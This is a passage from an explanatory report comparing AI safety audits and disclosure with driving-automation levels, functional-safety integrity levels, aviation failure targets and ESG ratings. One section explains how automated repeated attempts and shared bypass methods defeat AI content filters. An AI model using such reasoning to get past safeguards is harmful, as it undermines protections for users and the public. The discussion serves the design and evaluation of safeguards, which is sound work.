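Anthropic warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". The threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to word their disclosures vaguely, as it does with promises to consumers. Voluntary definitions could therefore make disclosure worse, because the companies with the best results would publish their results while the rest would keep writing that their safeguards "may fail to operate as intended".

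If every large developer had to report the same few figures, companies could no longer choose which ones to report, but they would concentrate on those figures and might neglect other risks. Some details are also dangerous to publish. A developer can safely report that 50 of 1,000 expert attacks succeeded, but describing those attacks would help future attackers.

The risk section of Anthropic's original prospectus already takes more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. A half-page table of test results, giving the test, date and model version for each, would be more useful to most investors than another 10,000 words of warnings. Somebody would still have to check the table, because the company would have written it.

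### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI audits, in which independent experts with access to confidential information would examine a whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction. Four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

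| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company supplies | Mainly what one system is like, if that information is right | The best current practice, and the proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More confidential material, with less reliance on the company's word | How well the company manages its risks more broadly | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
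| AAL-3 | The company's systems and processes, with few assumptions taken on trust | The same, with more confidence, but without ruling out serious deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to test whether the company is hiding something important | That there is no materially significant deception | Not yet feasible |

A developer might claim that no outsider can steal its model. To audit that claim at AAL-1, the auditor might read the company's security report and test one server. At AAL-2, the auditor might also interview engineers and inspect access records for the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor would need to be sure that the records were genuine and that no secret copy of the model existed elsewhere.

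METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research used internal data and interviews, much as an AAL-2 audit would, but it covered only one question. Investors should not read it as an opinion on the company's overall safety.

Some of the paper's more than 40 authors come from organisations that might sell audits or insurance, so those authors have an interest in demand for both. The paper acknowledges that the main weakness of audits in other industries is that the company being audited usually pays. It proposes disclosing financial ties, making people wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and creating a body to oversee the auditors, like the one that supervises accounting firms in the US. It also calls for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

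### An auditor needs something to measure against

A financial auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts follow published accounting rules, not on whether its finances are good. A safety auditor needs similar rules to check against.

The claim "Our safeguards are strong" is too vague for an auditor to check. A better claim would be, "The filters on the September version stop at least 95% of 1,000 attacks by experts who have 40 hours each." If the filters stop only 930 attacks, the claim is false, and a second auditor who repeats the test should get a similar result.

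Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would let auditors define their own measures so that a company cannot choose an easy test. But if each auditor uses a different test, investors cannot compare the results, and companies will look for the most lenient auditor. The paper proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from doing this. A common minimum test, to which auditors could add harder ones, would probably work better than either approach alone.

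Investors could easily confuse an audit's assurance level with the criterion the audit tests against. An AAL-4 audit might make it almost certain that a developer's filters stop 60% of attacks, as its weak policy requires. An AAL-1 audit might find, with much less certainty, that a rival's filters stop 99%. The first company could advertise the higher level even though its product is probably more dangerous.

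Audit findings also go out of date. Anthropic published four versions of its registration statement in 22 days, and developers often change their models. Brundage and colleagues propose that each audit list the assumptions behind it and expire automatically when one of them stops being true. Under this rule, a developer that replaced a filter an auditor tested in September could no longer cite the September result to people buying its shares in December.

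## Driving automation levels, safety integrity levels and sustainability ratings

Auditors have few published rules for checking an AI company's safety claims. Some older fields have more. Engineers who design safety equipment have shared a reliability scale since the late 1990s, and carmakers have shared a vocabulary for automated driving since 2014. Sustainability rating agencies have operated since the 1980s but still give the same company very different scores.

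### Six levels of driving automation

SAE International, an association of engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels in its J3016 standard. The levels depend on what SAE calls the dynamic driving task, which is everything a driver does from moment to moment in traffic: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens, planning manoeuvres and signalling. The task does not include choosing a destination.

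SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets the automation level according to who does each part of the driving task, who takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits (SAE calls this the fallback), and whether the system works only in certain conditions, such as daylight, a mapped city centre or slow motorway traffic.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating conditions |
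|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1. Driver assistance | Driver and system (one each) | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2. Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4. High | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5. Full | System | System | System | Anywhere a typically skilled person could reasonably drive |

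Suppose a lorry has dropped its load on the motorway, and the system cannot find a way past. At Level 2, the driver should have been watching and must steer round it. At Level 3, the driver did not have to watch, so the car alerts the driver to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4, the car stops safely by itself, even if the person in the driver's seat is asleep.

The standard requires enough time for the driver to respond but gives no figure, and "several seconds" is imprecise. A car at 108 km/h covers 30 metres a second, so if it allows five seconds to take over and the driver needs eight, it travels 90 metres with nobody properly in charge.

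A driving automation level describes a feature, so one car can have features at several levels. It might have Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant and Level 4 parking. Automatic emergency braking has no level of its own because it acts only for a moment and does not change the driver's job.

### A level is not a safety score

A car with a higher driving automation level is not necessarily safer. Suppose a Level 2 system and its driver crash once every two million kilometres, and a Level 4 taxi crashes once every million. The taxi has twice the crash rate despite its higher level. SAE warns readers not to call a feature unsafe just because it does not meet the definition of a level.

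A higher driving automation level does not necessarily mean more advanced technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car that handles mixed traffic and bad weather performs a much harder task. Anyone comparing two systems therefore needs to know their operating conditions as well as their levels.

The manufacturer assigns a feature's driving automation level based on how it designed the feature to work, and no set of tests can conclusively establish that level. A Level 4 prototype stays at Level 4 even if a test driver has to supervise it, and SAE still expects someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car to take over.

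The levels are good at describing who has which job. If the sleeping driver's car hits the lorry's load, everyone can agree that the car was supposed to signal for help and the driver was supposed to respond. SAE describes these roles as technical, not legal, so a court would still have to decide who was liable, and it might find that relying on a drowsy human was a design defect.

### How the levels got into law

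SAE's committee largely adopted a set of levels that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had already published, and added a sixth level, definitions of supporting terms and worked examples. SAE published the first edition in January 2014.

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, issued a rival five-level scale in May 2013, according to the Center for Automotive Research. In September 2016, 32 months after the first edition of SAE's standard, the Department of Transportation chose SAE's levels for national policy. Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance* reports that manufacturers became responsible for assigning levels by SAE's definitions, and that NHTSA would tell them if it disagreed.

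SAE's standard is voluntary, but carmakers could hardly ignore it once governments used it to decide which vehicles needed special permission. California DMV rules on testing autonomous vehicles, for instance, apply to Levels 3, 4 and 5. This gives manufacturers a reason to describe an ambitious feature as Level 2. Because the level reflects the manufacturer's intentions, a regulator would need design documents to prove that the feature belongs at a higher level.

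California's definition of an autonomous vehicle refers to the April 2021 edition of J3016 "as may be revised", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1398 (Gonzalez)*. The California Legislature's *Vehicle Code section 24011.5*, which restricts the names of Level 2 features, refers to the same edition without those words. If a new edition moved the boundary between Levels 2 and 3, the definition might change without section 24011.5 changing too. The same feature could then be autonomous under one law and only partial automation under the other.

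This could happen fairly soon, since work on a new joint edition with ISO began in August 2023, according to DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. A law that updates automatically stays current, but it also lets a committee change what the law covers without a vote in the legislature. Legislators face the same choice when they cite technical standards in AI laws.

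SAE limits the need for revisions by keeping J3016 general. In an interview with SAE International (2021), a contributor compared J3016 to a constitution, under which other SAE groups write more specific definitions. "Guardrail" could similarly have a short general definition, with separate ones for filters, permissions and human review.

### What the Tesla case decided

J3016 advises against the term "self-driving". Some people use it for a car with no driver in it, others for a car whose occupant isn't driving, and others for any car that does part of the driving. Tesla sold features called "Full Self-Driving Capability" and "Autopilot", both of which were Level 2, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Accused of False Advertising Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Features* (2022). The article covered complaints that California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses carmakers and dealers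 in the state, filed against Tesla on 28 July 2022.

The DMV objected not only to the names but also to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla argued that the DMV had known about "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, according to Electrek (2026).

Administrative law judge Juliet Cox heard the case over five days in July 2025 and sided with the DMV. She reasoned that a reasonable consumer would probably think a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without constant human attention. She wrote in her proposed order that this belief was wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter", as quoted in Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California*. CBT News reports that she found "Autopilot" misleading because the technology does not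 reach Levels 3, 4 or 5. Electrek quotes her as placing the names in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

The judge proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. On 16 December 2025, the California DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on hold permanently and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot" (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already renamed the other feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided any suspension. Konnath (2026) reports that Tesla then asked a Los Angeles court to throw out the order (*Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly'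 Called It A False Advertiser*).

The decision was about names and descriptions, so the DMV did not have to show that Tesla's cars crashed more often than others. The new names did not make the cars safer. The judge had to compare what buyers would believe with what the system was designed to do, which would have been harder without the levels because they gave her a settled description of the design. The courts hearing the states' cases against OpenAI can work out what parents would expect from a chatbot that "helps keep teens safe", but they have no equivalent scale for the product.

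Even with shared definitions, the DMV took more than three years to get from its first complaints to a decision. European regulators had more leverage because Tesla needed their approval. In October 2026, the company was backing away from the "Full Self-Driving" brand to help win that approval, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

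Customers have had less success. In the same month, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims*, 2026). The court found no proof that all of them had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website (Law360, *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*). California's naming law, in force since January 2023, could help with that problem. It requires that every buyer of a new car with a Level 2 feature receive a notice giving the feature's name, functions and limits. If a carmaker uses the same text in every notice, lawyers can show what every buyer was told. A similar notice for chatbots would cost little.

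### Could AI agents have levels?

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role, from an operator who directs the agent to an observer who only watches. SAE's method of asking who does what would also suit the bank's customer service agent.

| Nearest driving level | How the agent handles refunds | Who deals with a problem |
|---|---|---|
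| 2 | It prepares each refund, and an employee checks and approves it | The employee |
| 3 | It pays refunds itself and asks for help when it is unsure | An employee who must be available |
| 4 | It pays refunds up to €50 and freezes the claim if something goes wrong | The agent |

The bank could put a row of this table in its contract with the supplier. If the agent works at the level described in the second row but the bank has nobody on duty at night, the gap is obvious before a customer complains.

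The comparison between driving automation and AI agents gets weaker as the agent's work gets broader. Driving is one task, and SAE could list its parts. A general-purpose agent might answer a question about fees, write a program and book a flight, each with different dangers. A car can also stop fairly safely by pulling over, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system could leave them in a worse state than before.

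The SAE levels can usually specify one person who should take over the driving, whereas the bank, the platform and the developer each control part of the agent. A useful scale for AI would therefore have to specify a company as well as a human role.

### Turning a risk limit into a design

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, covers how often a system may fail, which levels of driving automation leave out. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment working correctly when needed. For example, a sensor may have to shut down an overheating reactor.

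The IEC began studying the subject in 1985, as factories replaced simple relays with programmable electronics. It published the standard in parts between 1998 and 2000 and revised it in 2010. No single law forced companies to adopt it, but safety regulators came to treat it as good practice. Other committees wrote versions for chemical plants, railways and cars, and buyers put it into contracts. After a fatal accident, a company that had ignored it would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

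An engineer starts with a hazard analysis, listing what could go wrong and why, how often it would happen and who would be hurt. The engineer then compares the risk with a tolerable level and works out how much more protection is needed. The standard sorts protective systems into four safety integrity levels (SILs), which have different failure rates depending on how the system works.

| SIL | System that acts only when needed: chance of failing | System that works all the time: average time between dangerous failures |
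|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 100 million to 1 billion hours |

Suppose a chemical plant has a pressurised tank, and a burst would kill anyone standing nearby.

1. A control valve sticks and the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year.
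2. A relief valve should release the pressure but fails one time in 100. That leaves 0.001 bursts a year.
3. One worker is near the tank 20% of the time, so the risk of a death is 0.0002 a year, or one in 5,000.
4. The company's limit for this hazard is one in a million a year.
5. The risk is 200 times too high. The company needs an automatic shutdown system that fails at most one time in 200, which is in the SIL 2 band.

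The engineer can then check a proposed design. If a component develops hidden dangerous faults at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals of length T, its average chance of being broken when needed is about λT/2, because a fault stays hidden for half an interval on average. With one fault per million hours and a test every year (8,760 hours), that chance is 0.0044, or about 1 in 230, which is low enough for this tank. With a test every two years, it is about 1 in 115, which is still SIL 2 but too high for this tank. A buyer who asked only for "SIL 2" could therefore get too little protection, as could a buyer who asked only for a chatbot graded "Good".

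IEC 61508 does not set the limit in step 4. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of one in a million as broadly acceptable, and one in 1,000 as about the most a worker should face. Between those figures, employers must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. The standard turns a society's limit into a specification for engineers, and it would work just as well with a stricter or looser one.

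### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators set a stricter target. A failure condition that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and no single failure may cause it. An aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years completes 90,000 hours, so at that rate its lifetime risk from one such condition is about 1 in 11,000.

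The one-in-a-billion figure came from experience. Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those involved aircraft systems, which gives one per ten million hours. Engineers assumed that an aircraft might have about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, so each was allowed one per billion flight hours.

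Test flights would take too long to prove such a rate. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without one, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of parts. For example, if two computers fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail during the same hour about once in ten billion hours. The calculation is wrong if the failures share a cause, such as a power cut that could stop both computers.

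The protection a safety integrity level provides also depends on the hazard analysis. Before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, Boeing had not classed the unintended activation of a flight control function as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly correct it. This misclassification meant that the stricter safety target for catastrophic failures did not apply, even though a single faulty sensor could activate the function.

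These figures cover random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, and the same input can trigger the same bug every time. IEC 61508 and the aviation rules therefore control software mainly by requiring stricter design, review and testing for more critical functions, and don't assign failure rates to programs. IEC 61508 also recommends against using AI to correct faults in software at SIL 2 and above. The industries with the best-known figures are thus cautious about applying them to ordinary programs, and even more so to AI models, which nobody fully understands.

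### Can a general-purpose model have a failure rate?

For a narrow use, a deployer can set a target miss rate for a guardrail and measure whether the guardrail meets it. Suppose 20,000 customers a year ask a bank's agent about refunds, the agent makes a false promise to one in 100, and the bank can tolerate ten false promises a year. Without a guardrail, the agent would make 200 false promises, so the bank needs a guardrail that misses no more than one in 20 of them. The bank could measure the miss rate because it knows which harm to look for, can count the conversations and can sample real ones.

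The method fails at its first step for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list all the model's hazards. A tank's designer knows that it might burst, but a chatbot's developer may not learn that people use it as a therapist until they have done so for months. The second step is also hard. Engineers have records of how often valves stick, but nobody knows how many people will try to make a weapon with a new model, and the model itself might lead more people to try.

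Attackers make a filter's failure rate misleading, a problem that pressure valves do not have. If a filter stops 99.9% of attempts, each independently, an attacker who automates 5,000 attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting through at least once. After one attempt succeeds, later attempts are no longer independent, because the attacker can reuse the method and post it online. The chance that an attempt gets through can then rise overnight from one in 1,000 to near certainty, even though the filter has not changed.

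Testing can still support modest claims. By the same rule as for aircraft, three million conversations without a harmful reply would give 95% confidence that harmful replies occur in fewer than one in a million conversations. But the result applies only to conversations like those in the test, and a new version of the model might need the whole test again.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, models the risk of AI misuse in nine kinds of cyberattack. It breaks each attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. Cybersecurity experts, and language models simulating experts, made these estimates from AI models' scores on two hacking benchmarks. The researchers then combined the estimates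 in repeated computer simulations to show the range of possible results. AI generally increased the estimated risk, though for different reasons in different scenarios.

A simplified example shows how such a model works. Suppose 100 criminal groups each make five attacks a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success causes $2 million in damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to eight and the success rate to 15%, the expected damage rises to $288 million. A critic can dispute one number, such as the 15%, and recalculate the total instead of having to judge the whole increase at once.

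The method's weakness is that many of its numbers are expert judgements, and a benchmark score is poor evidence of how a criminal gang would use a model in practice. A benchmark also stops being informative when the best models solve nearly all of it.

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a compromise in which developers use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions, because risk estimates are not yet reliable enough. That seems right for catastrophic misuse. For ordinary products, the more useful idea from functional safety may be to keep the protection simple and separate. Chemical plants often have a complicated control system and a much simpler shutdown system beside it. The bank's runtime rule on refund payments works in the same way, and its reliability would be far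 easier to establish than the model's.

### Six raters, one company

An agreed number is useful only if people measure it in the same way. Measurement is inconsistent in the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that investors use to choose shares, because each agency writes its own definition of a good company. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six prominent agencies: KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI.

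The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' scores always moved together. At 0.54, one agency's scores account for only about 29% of the variation in another's. Credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, by contrast, have a correlation above 0.9.

To find out why, the researchers sorted 709 indicators from the six agencies into 64 common categories. They then estimated the weight each agency gave each category and split the disagreement into three parts. The last column gives comparable examples for AI.

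| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from ESG | Similar case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement: judging the same thing differently | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One test scores single replies about self-harm, another scores long conversations |
| Scope: covering different things | 38% | One agency includes lobbying and another leaves it out | One benchmark includes financial advice and another leaves it out |
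| Weight: valuing things differently | 6% | One agency cares more about labour practices than lobbying | One buyer cares more about privacy than about hate speech |

Most of the rating agencies' disagreement would have remained even if they had agreed on a list of categories and how much each one counts. They also differed on some facts that anyone could look up, such as whether a company's chief executive also chaired its board. This casts serious doubt on whether a shared hazard taxonomy will make AI safety results comparable. The taxonomy sets the scope of testing, but the results depend more on the prompts, the settings and the rules for marking answers.

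The shares come from ESG ratings and might be quite different for AI. Scope and weights matter a great deal when a benchmark's categories determine which of two models ranks first, as they did with GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Nobody seems to have done the same calculation for AI safety tests, though it would not be very difficult because several benchmarks have covered the same models.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influences its scores in particular categories. This is possibly because analysts specialise in companies, so the person who admires a firm's climate policy also scores its labour practices. Similarly, an AI auditor who likes a developer's openness could mark its filters generously. An audit firm could reduce the effect by giving each category to a different person and hiding the developer's name where possible.

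### Why the raters never had to agree

The J3016 driving automation levels spread because a government had to know which cars needed a permit, and the IEC 61508 safety integrity levels spread because engineers had to defend their designs to regulators and customers. Nobody forced ESG rating agencies to use one definition. An agency can sell a distinctive rating for decades, and its method is part of the product. A 2024 EU law requires agencies to disclose more about their methods but does not prescribe one.

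There is a decent argument for not standardizing sustainability ratings. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose a standard rating because it would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could manipulate and nobody would have much reason to improve. They also find some useful information in the existing scores, especially about stock returns. If the raters' errors differ, an investor can combine several noisy ratings into a better estimate than any single rating gives.

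Berg's (2025) summary of the research in *Aggregate Confusion* distinguishes the information companies disclose from how raters interpret it. Standard disclosures help, but regulating how raters interpret them could hold back better methods. For AI, this would mean requiring every developer to report the same kinds of raw results and letting evaluators combine them as they like.

Berg also points out that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, have no single outcome to check them against. A borrower either repays or defaults, and an agency that keeps giving high grades to companies that default will lose credibility. "Safe AI" is more like ESG because it includes privacy, weapons and self-harm, and no single event would show that an overall score was wrong. Some parts of it are closer to credit, since a bank can count false refund promises and a hospital can count missed diagnoses.

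AI testers also have an advantage over ESG raters, who depend mostly on what companies report and cannot repeat the year they are rating. A tester can put the same 1,000 questions to the same version of a model as often as needed, so two laboratories that get different results can trace the cause, as long as they do it before the developer replaces the model.
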